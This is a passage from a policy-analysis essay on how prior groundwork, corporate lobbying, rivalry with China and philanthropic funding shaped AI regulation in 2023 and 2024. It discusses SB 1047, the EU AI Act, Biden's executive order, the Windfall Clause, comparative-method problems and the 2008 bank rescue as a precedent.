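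Corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the AI lobbyists in 2023, but Cheng and Tanglis found that technology firms hired only about 20%. Banks, carmakers, drug companies and universities hired many of the others. Spending figures are even less specific to AI because they also include companies' lobbying on issues such as children's safety, privacy and patents. Meta, for example, spent $24.2 million on all federal lobbying in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

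It is also hard to tell from these counts whether lobbying caused policy or resulted from it. The number of lobbyists contacting the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. Biden signed his order on 30 October, a month into the fourth quarter, and Cheng and Tanglis attribute the growth partly to it. Using the annual total to explain the order would therefore mean counting some lobbying that the order prompted.

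According to ABC News, lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's campaign a success because Congress had passed no AI regulation. If they are right, lobbying explains why Congress did so little, but the president's extensive action on AI needs another explanation.

### Influence outside the disclosures

Companies also affect policy in ways that lobbyists do not have to disclose. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked about this in 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

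| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Executives' status as experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting can take many forms. Interviewees described companies holding workshops for officials on which AI risks mattered, and publishing voluntary safety policies that could become the template for regulation. Companies also told officials that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China.

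Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI yet met that definition. The majority feared that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

The numbers in the table are counts of interviews, so they don't show how much any channel changed a law. The study also leaves out special interests other than companies, so it can't compare the companies with the people who did the groundwork. RAND is one of the interests it leaves out. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, whose supporters paid for the study and whose staff had supplied drafts of Biden's order. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the results.

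In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) apply Kingdon's framework to the largest technology firms. Kingdon describes problems, ready solutions and political will as "streams" that run more or less separately until a policy window opens. The paper adds a technology stream centred on these firms. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh treat ChatGPT's release and the spread of generative AI as a "focusing event", one that suddenly directs attention to an issue, and argue that it concentrated more power in the firms.

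Khanal and colleagues list what the firms do in each of the original streams on a poster of the same title. The firms hire researchers and sponsor journalism, which affects what people see as a problem. They offer governments technical solutions that run on infrastructure the firms already own, so adopting them is cheap. They also finance politicians and hire former officials. If one firm is active in all three streams, the streams are no longer independent, and a policy window favours that firm over an outsider who has prepared a good draft.

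This seriously challenges the usual account of groundwork, in which a good idea is developed before there is an opportunity to adopt it. But the AI risk community did much the same things on a smaller scale, publishing warnings, developing tests and helping to place fellows in Congress. Because the framework fits both groups so well, it can help describe what they did, but it can't establish which of them changed a particular policy.

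### One set of numbers, two answers

We want to know how strongly groundwork affected policy, but companies also affected policy through lobbying. These effects are hard to separate because the groundwork may have influenced the companies, or the companies may have influenced the groundwork.

Companies are a confounder if they paid for the groundwork and also lobbied. But if earlier safety work shaped the companies' founders, staff and positions, the companies are a mediator, meaning a step through which the groundwork has its effect.

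In an invented example, officials considered 200 proposals during a surge of attention. Half of the proposals were based on groundwork, and companies supported some in each half.

| | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork, company support | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| No groundwork, company support | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Groundwork, no company support | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No groundwork, no company support | 80 | 8 | 10% |

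Governments adopted 44 of the 100 proposals with groundwork and 16 of the 100 without, a difference of 28 percentage points. When we compare only proposals with the same level of company support, the difference falls to 10 points in both the supported and the unsupported group.

If companies picked the proposals that suited them and paid for groundwork on those, the effect of the groundwork is 10 points, and the other 18 come from the companies' own influence. If the groundwork persuaded the companies to support the proposals, its effect is 28 points, because winning over the companies was part of what it achieved. Studying more proposals of the same kind would not show which estimate is right, because that depends on how the companies came to hold their positions.

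Sometimes 10 points is the right answer even when companies are a mediator. A donor who expects companies to be hostile in the next crisis would want to know what groundwork achieves without their help.

By 2023, groundwork on AI policy and company interests were linked in both directions. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which all lobbied governments, had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, a non-profit that works on responsible uses of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Future of Life Institute and then led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In such cases an analyst should adjust for the commercial interest.

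At least as much evidence points to influence in the other direction. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quotes Altman telling the Senate that OpenAI's founders had believed AI "creates serious risks". In February 2023 he had credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start the company. Founders have reasons to tell such stories, but Altman was giving credit to a man who was calling his work reckless.

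Dates help decide particular cases. The self-copying tests existed before Altman recommended them to the Senate, so an analyst who adjusted for OpenAI's support would remove the route through which the groundwork reached the senators. The order of events is much less clear for licensing, because company staff and outside researchers developed that idea together.

In principle, researchers could adjust for what the companies would have wanted anyway, given their products and competitors, without adjusting for their staff's safety beliefs. Nobody has the 2023 data to do this. The remaining option is to look for cases where the companies' commercial interests and their staff's safety beliefs led to different policies.

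### China, Bletchley and the national champions

International rivalry is also hard to separate from groundwork. The US government imposed controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, so it was already treating large-scale computing as a security matter before ChatGPT's release.

Rivalry with China is a confounder. It helped persuade Congress in 2018 to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Matheny, and it gave Washington think tanks a reason to study AI. It also gave the White House its own reason in 2023 to find out who was training very large models. An estimate of the groundwork's effect should therefore adjust for rivalry.

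The chip controls may instead be a mediator, as Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House suggested. Other CSET researchers published proposals in 2020 and 2021 for restricting China's access to chipmaking technology, and one of them, Saif Khan, later worked on technology policy in the White House. CSET did not cause the rivalry itself, so an analyst can hold the rivalry constant, but should be wary of holding the controls constant because that could remove part of the groundwork's effect.

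International rivalry also pushed American policy both toward regulation and away from it. Rivalry explains quite well why the executive order required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. It explains less well why American developers had to report their safety tests, and it hardly explains the clause about models that evade human control. Companies also used the same rivalry to argue against regulation, according to people interviewed by Wei and colleagues.

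Britain wanted a leading role. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said he hoped to make the country the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Britain had left the European Union and had no say over the AI Act, and only three months earlier Sunak's government had published a plan for light regulation with no new regulator. The wish for a leading role is a good explanation for holding a summit, but not for its focus on safety, since Sunak could have held one on AI in medicine or on jobs.

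Britain could plausibly lead on safety because Google DeepMind was in London and researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had studied the risks for years. The ambition to lead probably explains much of Britain's decision to act, and the groundwork helps explain why it chose safety. Sunak also invited China to the AI Safety Summit despite objections from within his own party, which suggests that shutting China out was not his main aim.

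Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, were Europe's main hopes of competing with the American companies, so France and Germany had an interest in protecting them. In November 2023 the two governments, joined by Italy, proposed that makers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, instead of binding rules in the AI Act. National interest therefore worked against the policy that the groundwork favoured, and can't explain why Europe adopted a version of that policy anyway.

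### When companies and safety advocates disagreed

If companies and safety advocates want the same rule and get it, it is hard to tell how much influence either group had. Disputes between them are more informative, and there were several during the surge.

| Measure | For | Against | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety's political arm, Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, some Democrats in Congress | Passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor |
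| EU duties for the most powerful models | European Parliament, safety groups, digital-rights groups | France, Germany, Italy, Mistral | Binding law, with concessions |
| US reporting duty | White House, RAND staff | NetChoice, some investors and open-source developers | Imposed by presidential order |
| US federal licensing | OpenAI, Microsoft, Alstott of RAND, some senators | IBM, many open-source developers | Nothing enacted |

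SB 1047 is the clearest case. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which applied only to very large models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and could have made them liable if the model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that Congress should make such rules and that it would drive engineers out of California.

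But the companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July, and Wiener accepted several of them, including a limit on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some companies that opposed the bill, urged Newsom to sign it.

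That letter is slight evidence that the companies were mediators, since some of those employees had gone into AI because of safety concerns. It also shows that "the companies" is a poor variable, because OpenAI's management and part of its staff were on different sides.

Newsom said in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security. The message doesn't show whether he meant this or whether the lobbying persuaded him. The experts he then chose to advise on an alternative included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill.

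The bill's passage through both chambers is hard to attribute to company lobbying, because most of the companies that spoke up opposed it. Its passage is better evidence than anything that happened in Washington that the groundwork had political influence of its own. But that influence was not enough to win the governor's approval.

Safety advocates did better in Europe. Parliament's officials walked out of a negotiating meeting in November 2023 when France and Germany resisted any binding rules for foundation models. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined Mistral and lobbied to exempt it. Another expert mentioned attempts to widen the exception for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced.

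The negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act places binding duties on makers of the most powerful models, including open-source ones. Makers of less powerful open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024. Later that month Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, which made the case for sparing a European champion look weaker.

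The groundwork explains what the extra duties contain better than it explains why they survived the negotiations. OpenAI had supported a separate category for foundation models, and the smaller firms that build products on other companies' models had a commercial reason to want the makers of those models to bear the duties, so the result doesn't show that safety advocates beat the whole industry. Parliament could also block the Act, whatever anyone had prepared.

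The American reporting duty is much less informative, because the companies had little reason to fight it. A company whose model reached the threshold only had to report what it was doing. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, still dismissed the order as a wish list of red tape, and Andreessen Horowitz and several technology founders complained to Biden that its definition of a powerful model was too broad. But OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly asked for licensing, which is far stricter. The duty would probably have looked much the same whether the companies or the safety advocates had more influence.

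Licensing is a useful test because it had both advance groundwork and company support. Alstott had sent congressional staff a detailed proposal, two of the most important AI companies asked for licensing, and senators of both parties liked the general idea. Congress still did not enact it, so the groundwork and the leading companies' support were not enough, even together. The companies may not have tried very hard, though. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

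Across the four measures, American governments adopted only the rule that burdened the companies least. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that groundwork in the United States, unlike in Europe, led to rules only to the extent that the companies would accept them.

### The capture argument and the reply

Some critics say that the companies captured the agenda in 2023. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), published that October, charged that executives of OpenAI and Hugging Face had testified before Congress to promote industry-friendly interpretations of AI risks. On this reading, the companies welcomed talk of extinction because rules against a future catastrophe would barely affect the products they were selling. The reporting threshold and the voluntary commitments fit this reading well, since they covered only models more powerful than any on the market. The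 companies had much more to lose from rules on discrimination, working conditions and copyright, which concerned existing products.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) have since tried to map such influence in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles around large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, with techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are a reasonable place to look for attempts at influence, but they are weaker evidence of whether the attempts worked, because a journalist can report a meeting more easily than its effect on a law.

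The usual reply is that the companies fought binding rules whenever such rules came close to passing. OpenAI tried to keep its models out of the EU's high-risk class, and later it, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. If the companies had invented the concern about catastrophe for their own benefit, they would have had little reason to oppose a bill that used that concern to regulate only the largest developers. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak rules, which fits this pattern. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a related tactic from earlier policy debates, a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that put off regulation until long after it was needed.

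The older theory of capture, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep out newcomers, does not fit 2023 very well. Altman told senators that licensing should spare small companies and open-source projects. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business with "billion-dollar training runs", since the cost already keeps most competitors out. Accusations of capture can also serve a commercial purpose. Wei and colleagues question whether some of them are sincere, and list Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, among the accusers.

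The critics and their opponents can both be largely right. A company can welcome a concern while it leads only to promises and reports, then resist it once it leads to liability. OpenAI called for federal licensing in 2023 and opposed a state law in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. The two positions are consistent, but a company risks little by asking for a federal law when Congress seems unlikely to pass one.

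The capture argument also gives a reason for groundwork. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers who act in haste and know little about a technology turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. A government that already had independent experts and tested proposals would depend less on those companies. But in 2023 many of the available experts had worked for AI companies, taken their money or written papers with their staff, so the groundwork offered governments only a partial alternative to company expertise.

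If the critics are right, governments adopted parts of the groundwork because they were harmless to the companies, and counting adopted ideas overstates the groundwork's influence. If their opponents are right, the groundwork threatened the companies but usually failed to shape binding rules. Neither account explains very well why the European duties for the most powerful models are binding, even though three large governments tried to replace them with codes of conduct.

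## How many kinds of preparation can be told apart

A donor who believes that groundwork shaped the rules of 2023 and 2024 still has to decide whether to fund a draft bill, a test, a fellow's salary or a publicity campaign next time. One of these may have had much more effect than the others in 2023.

The groundwork came in six kinds: written proposals, technical methods, people placed in government, expert networks, standing organisations, and public communication such as open letters, books and interviews. *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field from the Institute for Law & AI, has a similar list of "assets", meaning resources people can use to influence a decision-maker. It includes technical insights, worked-out policies, networks of advocates, and narratives. It leaves out organisations and treats a job close to decision-makers as a way of delivering an asset. That view has some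 merit, because a fellow in a senator's office matters mostly for the proposals and contacts they bring. This makes it hard to credit any one kind of preparation alone.

### What each kind would leave behind

| Kind | Trace to expect if it mattered | What else could leave that trace |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposals | An unusual definition, number or legal power that appears first in an outside draft and then in an official text | Both texts copying an older rule |
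| Technical methods | Government testers running the same procedure | A procedure so obvious that anyone would choose it |
| People placed in government | Drafts with their changes; a policy that shifts when they arrive or leave | An office that had already decided and hired to match |
| Expert networks | Invitations and visitor logs showing whom officials called first | Officials calling people who were famous anyway |
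| Standing organisations | Staff and finished work within weeks of a request | A new body hiring just as fast |
| Public communication | Politicians repeating its words; opinion that moves after a campaign | News coverage of ChatGPT itself |

A missing trace is stronger evidence against some kinds of preparation than others. If a written proposal shaped a law, some of its content should appear in the law, so a researcher who finds none can be fairly confident that the proposal had no effect on it. A network may influence a law through a phone call that nobody wrote down, so a missing trace reveals less about whether the network mattered. Judging by traces alone will therefore favour proposals over networks, regardless of which mattered more.

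At least one piece of public communication reached the top of the European Commission. In September 2023 its President, Ursula von der Leyen, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in her yearly address to the European Parliament. It is much harder to argue that the statement changed the AI Act, because Parliament had settled its position on foundation models three months earlier.

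### Five governments and sixty-four combinations

To separate the six kinds by comparing countries, a researcher would score each country on each kind and see which scores correlate with government action. If each kind is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. About five jurisdictions did enough during the surge to be worth scoring: the United States, Britain, the European Union, China and, if states count, California. At least 59 combinations therefore have no case.

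The researcher could ignore combinations and assume that each kind adds a fixed amount:

action = a + b₁ × proposals + b₂ × methods + b₃ × people + b₄ × networks + b₅ × organisations + b₆ × communication

This formula has seven unknowns, but five jurisdictions supply only five equations, so infinitely many sets of effects fit the facts equally well. Dropping two kinds of preparation leaves five unknowns, the four remaining effects and the constant a, which five equations can determine. But the formula will then usually fit perfectly whatever the outcomes were, even if they had nothing to do with AI, and no observations remain to test it.

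Political scientists have long worried about this problem, which Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, summed up as "many variables, small number of cases". Collier writes in *The Comparative Method* that the capacity to choose among explanations by statistical comparison "rapidly diminishes" as the number of explanations approaches the number of cases.

Lijphart suggested finding more cases, merging variables that measure much the same thing, choosing cases that are alike in most other respects, and concentrating on the most important variables. In 1975, according to notes on his work at adambrown.info, he cut the list to two remedies, adding cases or reducing the number of variables. Adding cases would help less here because many of the remaining governments borrowed from the first few. Merging variables is more promising. Sorting the six kinds of preparation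 into two groups leaves only four combinations, although the answer will then apply to the groups rather than to each kind.

Lijphart's advice on choosing similar cases is the most useful for 2023. He repeats another scholar's suggestion of comparing cabinet and presidential government in Manitoba and North Dakota instead of Britain and the United States, because the two neighbours have so much else in common. John Stuart Mill, who described the logic of such comparisons in the nineteenth century, thought applying it to politics was "completely out of the question" because no two societies are alike enough. Lijphart considered that standard too strict.

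### Ragin's truth tables

In the 1980s the American sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis for studies with too few cases for ordinary statistics. The researcher marks each condition as present or absent in each case, lists every combination and its outcome in a "truth table", and then removes conditions that made no difference. Suppose two governments had test methods and people in office, and both founded a testing institute, but only one had a publicity campaign. If they were otherwise alike, the campaign was unnecessary.

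Ragin's method suits the subject in one respect, because it is designed to find effects that depend on a combination of conditions. A test may be useless to a government with nobody able to run it, but a formula that adds up separate effects treats the test as equally useful to every government. The method's table also shows the empty rows, which are combinations with no cases, so an analyst who wants to simplify the table has to say what would have happened in them.

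For 2023 there would be at least 59 such guesses. If five cases fell at random among 64 rows, the chance that each had its own row would be about 85%. In that case, no two cases could contradict each other, and the method would produce a tidy explanation for any outcome.

### Who paid

The same few funders paid for several kinds of groundwork, often in the same places, so the kinds were not randomly distributed across the real cases. Open Philanthropy's funding appears in the records most often.

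Open Philanthropy's largest early grant shows how different kinds of preparation can arrive together. The funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $55 million over five years for CSET, on paper a grant for a standing organisation. But Muehlhauser (2019), announcing it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, introduced the centre through its leader, Jason Matheny, who had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and head of the intelligence agencies' research organisation. The grant therefore also paid for Matheny's network.

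Smaller grants supported other kinds of preparation. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to the Alignment Research Center, recorded in *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a larger grant that month to Hendrycks's organisation. Open Philanthropy also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI's research and its work to "develop a talent pipeline". Open Philanthropy's sister fund gave money to the Horizon Institute, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings.

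| Recipient | Amount | Date | Kinds the money could have supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55,000,000 | January 2019 | Organisation, network, proposals, future officials |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $1,500,000 | After December 2021 | Organisation, proposals, future officials |
| Horizon Institute | $100,000 | 2022 | People placed in government |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | November 2022 | Technical methods |
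| Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | November 2022 | Technical methods, networks |

Open Philanthropy paid for academic contacts too. It gave $1,433,000 for a Center for AI Safety philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, and $500,000 for interns at a Berkeley research centre. The clearest payment for public communication was a further $4,025,729 to the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, a month before the statement on extinction. That payment came after ChatGPT's release, so it can't count as groundwork. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* describes the Center's work as "research, field-building, and advocacy".

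There were other funders. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* mentions grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pools donations from a few wealthy people. One of them, Jed McCaleb, gave the centre about $17,000 in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*. That is far less than Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million. The main exception is the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and got most of its wealth from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021.

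Funders are a common cause of the different kinds of preparation. A funder who expects Washington to take AI seriously may pay for a think tank, a fellowship and a test all at once, which makes their effects impossible to separate. Suppose every jurisdiction with test methods also had sympathetic people in government. One analyst could credit all the results to the methods and another to the people, and both explanations would fit the data equally well, whether there were five jurisdictions or 500.

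These records don't allow a much finer breakdown of the money. The table's three grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center and the Center for AI Safety were for general support, so the recipients could spend them as they thought best. Some later records are even less informative. Two gifts to Horizon in 2024, worth almost $11 million together, came through charities that pass on money for other donors, and the larger one's listed purpose is "HEALTH". A search for funders that Horizon shares with another organisation could easily miss one.

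### Comparing proposals before one government

A researcher learns more by comparing proposals than by comparing countries. Dozens of proposals reached Washington in 2023, all facing the same president and Congress. They differed in whether someone had drafted them before the surge, whether a working method existed, whether they had an ally in office and whether the public had heard of them. This comparison follows Lijphart's advice to compare similar cases, but applies it within one government.

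*Advanced AI Governance* would be a reasonable list to start from. It came out late in 2023, before the outcome of most proposals was known, and it includes pauses, licences, chip controls, new agencies, treaties and international laboratories. The researcher would have to date every entry, because many were products of the surge. The list also covers "at best ~70%" of the relevant work by its own estimate, and it notes that the field had produced more organised writing on the problem than on concrete proposals.

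Twenty clauses of Executive Order 14110 are closer to one observation than to twenty, because Biden adopted the order's dozens of measures with one signature and some of the same people helped to draft several of them.

The kinds of preparation can also be compared by date. Technical methods and public communication came into use months before any proposal became a rule. When OpenAI released GPT-4, 104 days after ChatGPT, it also published the Alignment Research Center's test results. The pause letter followed on day 112, the White House commitments on day 233, and Biden's order on day 334.

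Speed depends heavily on whose consent one needs. Anyone can publish a letter, while an executive order has to pass through many offices. Speed also doesn't prove preparation, since Italy blocked ChatGPT around day 121 without help from people who worked on AI risk. Comparing things that needed the same official's consent would be fairer. In September 2023 Hogarth's taskforce announced its first outside partners, including the Alignment Research Center's testing team, the Center for AI Safety, and Trail of Bits, a company known for ordinary software security. Officials could evidently sign up an organisation from outside the AI risk community just as fast. Unlike Trail of Bits, the testing team had a set of tests for dangerous abilities, so the comparison slightly favours methods over organisations as the source of the head start.

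### Prepared or not, adopted or not

The simplest comparison sorts proposals by whether anyone had worked them out before 2023 and whether a government or leading company had adopted them by the end of 2024.

| | Adopted by the end of 2024 | Not adopted by then |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared before 2023 | Tests of whether a model can copy itself; watermarks and labels for AI-made content | The Windfall Clause; a "CERN for AI" |
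| Not prepared before 2023 | US reporting of large training runs | The six-month pause |

The Alignment Research Center's self-copying tests were later included in the White House commitments and the British institute's plans. Other people had prepared too, as the history of watermarking shows. A group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft published a technical standard for tracing the origin of images and video in January 2022, and Chinese regulators wrote labelling rules before ChatGPT came out. Biden's order then called for guidance on watermarks, and the EU's Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-made content.

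The reporting rule is in the bottom row because its first known public draft dates from April 2023. The pause is there because its authors defined it in terms of GPT-4, released eight days before their letter. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 0.1% that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all large training runs for safety reasons before 2026.

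The prepared-but-unused cell matters most because it can reverse the conclusion even when the adopted proposals stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments adopted 6 prepared proposals and 5 of 25 unprepared ones, or 20%. If only 4 prepared proposals went unused, the adoption rate for prepared proposals was 60%, and preparation would appear to triple the chance of adoption. If 54 went unused, the rate was 10%, half that of unprepared proposals.

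### A clause that nobody signed

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A signatory would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy:

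1% × $2.412 trillion + 20% × $2.32 trillion = $488 billion a year

They assumed a 1% chance of such profits by 2060 and discounted future payments at 10% a year, so the promise would cost a company about $649 million in 2019. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their stated inputs seem to put the cost nearer $1.1 billion if the payments start in 2060, but that is still cheap for a company that expects to transform the world economy.

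O'Keefe and colleagues also addressed the legal objection that directors may not give away shareholders' money on this scale. American courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors could expect at the time. They compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. *England & Wales & Windfalls* examined English law and identified a smaller concern, that regulators might treat adoption by the whole industry as a breach of competition law. During the surge, *Democratising AI* (2023) still presented the clause as a middle way in case taxes proved insufficient.

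Besides being well drafted, the clause came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and O'Keefe's contact address on the paper was at OpenAI. Even so, no major AI company adopted it. AABoyles (2020) asked forecasters about this in May 2020, in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025. Because the question was public long before ChatGPT, nobody can have picked the clause as an example after seeing how it turned out.

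The clause is still weak evidence that preparing proposals for governments is futile. It needed only the consent of companies and no political majority, which O'Keefe and colleagues counted as an advantage, so it did not test how governments respond to prepared proposals. In Kingdon's terms, it was also a ready solution to a different problem from the one that had opened the policy window. Profits of a tenth of a percent of world output would have been roughly $100 billion in 2023, when OpenAI was losing money.

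Two less well-known proposals are better tests of governments. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States in 2016, and in 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva. *Advanced AI Governance* includes both proposals, and neither institution existed at the end of 2024. However, both proposals were much less detailed than the Windfall Clause, so they may show only that an idea needs more development than an article can give it.

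### Two coders, two tables

Two careful coders could fill in the table quite differently. A strict coder would call a proposal prepared only if someone had written a text that a government could enact. The self-copying tests would move to the bottom row, since the Alignment Research Center had a method but no draft rule, and the top left cell would be nearly empty. A lenient coder would count any earlier version of the idea as preparation. People had called for moratoria on advanced AI long before 2023, and researchers had measured training runs since 2018, so the pause and the reporting rule would both move up. That would leave almost nothing in the bottom row to compare with the prepared proposals.

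Adoption is also hard to score. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether three companies would each set up such a committee by 2025. OpenAI did, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Coders could score that result as adoption by a leading company or as failure at two of the three companies.

A partial remedy is to divide the work. One person dates the earlier papers without looking up what happened to them, while another scores the outcomes without knowing which proposals appeared in earlier papers. They should fix their definitions first and publish how often a second pair of coders agrees with them. But anyone who followed AI policy in 2023 already knows how the pause letter ended, so the coders should probably come from outside the field.

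### Contents and carriers

The proposals do support some distinctions. Washington adopted the reporting rule without any known public draft from before the surge, and nobody signed the Windfall Clause although it had a very thorough one, so an early public draft was neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. Two cases are enough to establish this, which is the kind of conclusion Ragin's method is designed to find. They don't show that drafts are useless, since a draft may well raise the chance of adoption without guaranteeing it. Lijphart warns against rejecting a general tendency because of one contrary case, and admits that he once did so himself over a single stable period in Dutch politics.

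Publicity can also be told apart from the other kinds of preparation. The pause letter had far more publicity than the reporting rule and achieved much less as policy, and the organisation behind the letter had its own source of money. However, the two proposals differed so much in what they called for that we can infer little from the comparison about what publicity would have done for a modest proposal. Technical methods can be identified by their distinctive content. For example, a government's plan to test whether a model can copy itself could have come from few sources.

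Proposals, methods and public statements are the contents of preparation, and they leave dated texts. People in government, networks and organisations are the carriers that bring those contents to officials. The evidence from 2023 can't separate the effects of the three carriers. Matheny, for example, combined all three, so crediting any one of his roles would be arbitrary. To separate them, a researcher would need cases in which one carrier was missing, such as a well-connected think tank with no former staff in government. Funders had good reason not to create such cases. The 2023 evidence therefore can't help a donor choose between a fellowship and a think tank.

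## Comparing 2023 with other crises and with 2026

One surge can't show which kinds of preparation work, so people who favour preparing early often point to other crises. They usually claim that legislators in an emergency pass whatever somebody has already written. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay by gabsherm for people who want to influence AI policy after a crisis, says bluntly that the content of American crisis laws is "determined almost entirely by proposals that were already written", along with existing relationships and trusted people.

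The essay calls its larger argument for preparation a hypothesis and gives three laws as examples: the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the bank rescue of 2008 and the cyber-incident reporting law of 2022. It notes that all three came out of relationships inside government, which should worry a donor who funds work outside government.

### The Treasury's three pages

According to the essay, Congress built the bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This seems to combine two documents. The Treasury sent Congress its three-page bill on 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The older document was a memo of options by Swagel, then the Treasury's senior economist, and his colleague Neel Kashkari, which went through more than a dozen versions in March and April 2008 (Swagel 2009). According to a draft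 history published by Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had asked his staff for options in February, and the memo was nicknamed "Break the Glass".

The memo listed four ways the government could help banks that were short of capital: buy their bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Swagel and Kashkari had a $500 billion fund in mind because one estimate put the banks' mortgage losses at $250 billion.

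All of this needed a vote in Congress, and in April the economy was still growing. Swagel writes that the Treasury could ask for such a fund only if Paulson and the head of the Federal Reserve announced that the financial system was close to collapse, by which time it might be too late. In September they made roughly that announcement, and the list of options was nearly the same as in the spring.

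The bill had a large advantage once it reached Congress. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) points out that the hearings dealt only with Paulson's proposal and that Congress invited no independent witnesses with other ideas. The House voted the plan down on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. The amended version that Congress passed on 3 October added several layers of oversight but kept the core, a $700 billion fund that the Treasury could use largely as it chose.

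Within two weeks, the Treasury had decided to start by buying stakes in banks instead, and it never held the auctions it had been designing for the bad assets. The spring memo listed both options, so it is a better guide to what happened than the three pages.

This example supports the claim that officials in a crisis turn to options they have already studied. It is weaker evidence about the kind of groundwork people did on AI. Staff of the minister who would use the memo wrote it, and they did most of the work after the first large investment bank, Bear Stearns, had collapsed. People in the markets came up with the idea of buying bad assets and kept suggesting it, so the Treasury would probably have considered it in September anyway. The memo may have saved days or weeks, which could have been valuable, but that is a smaller achievement than supplying the policy.

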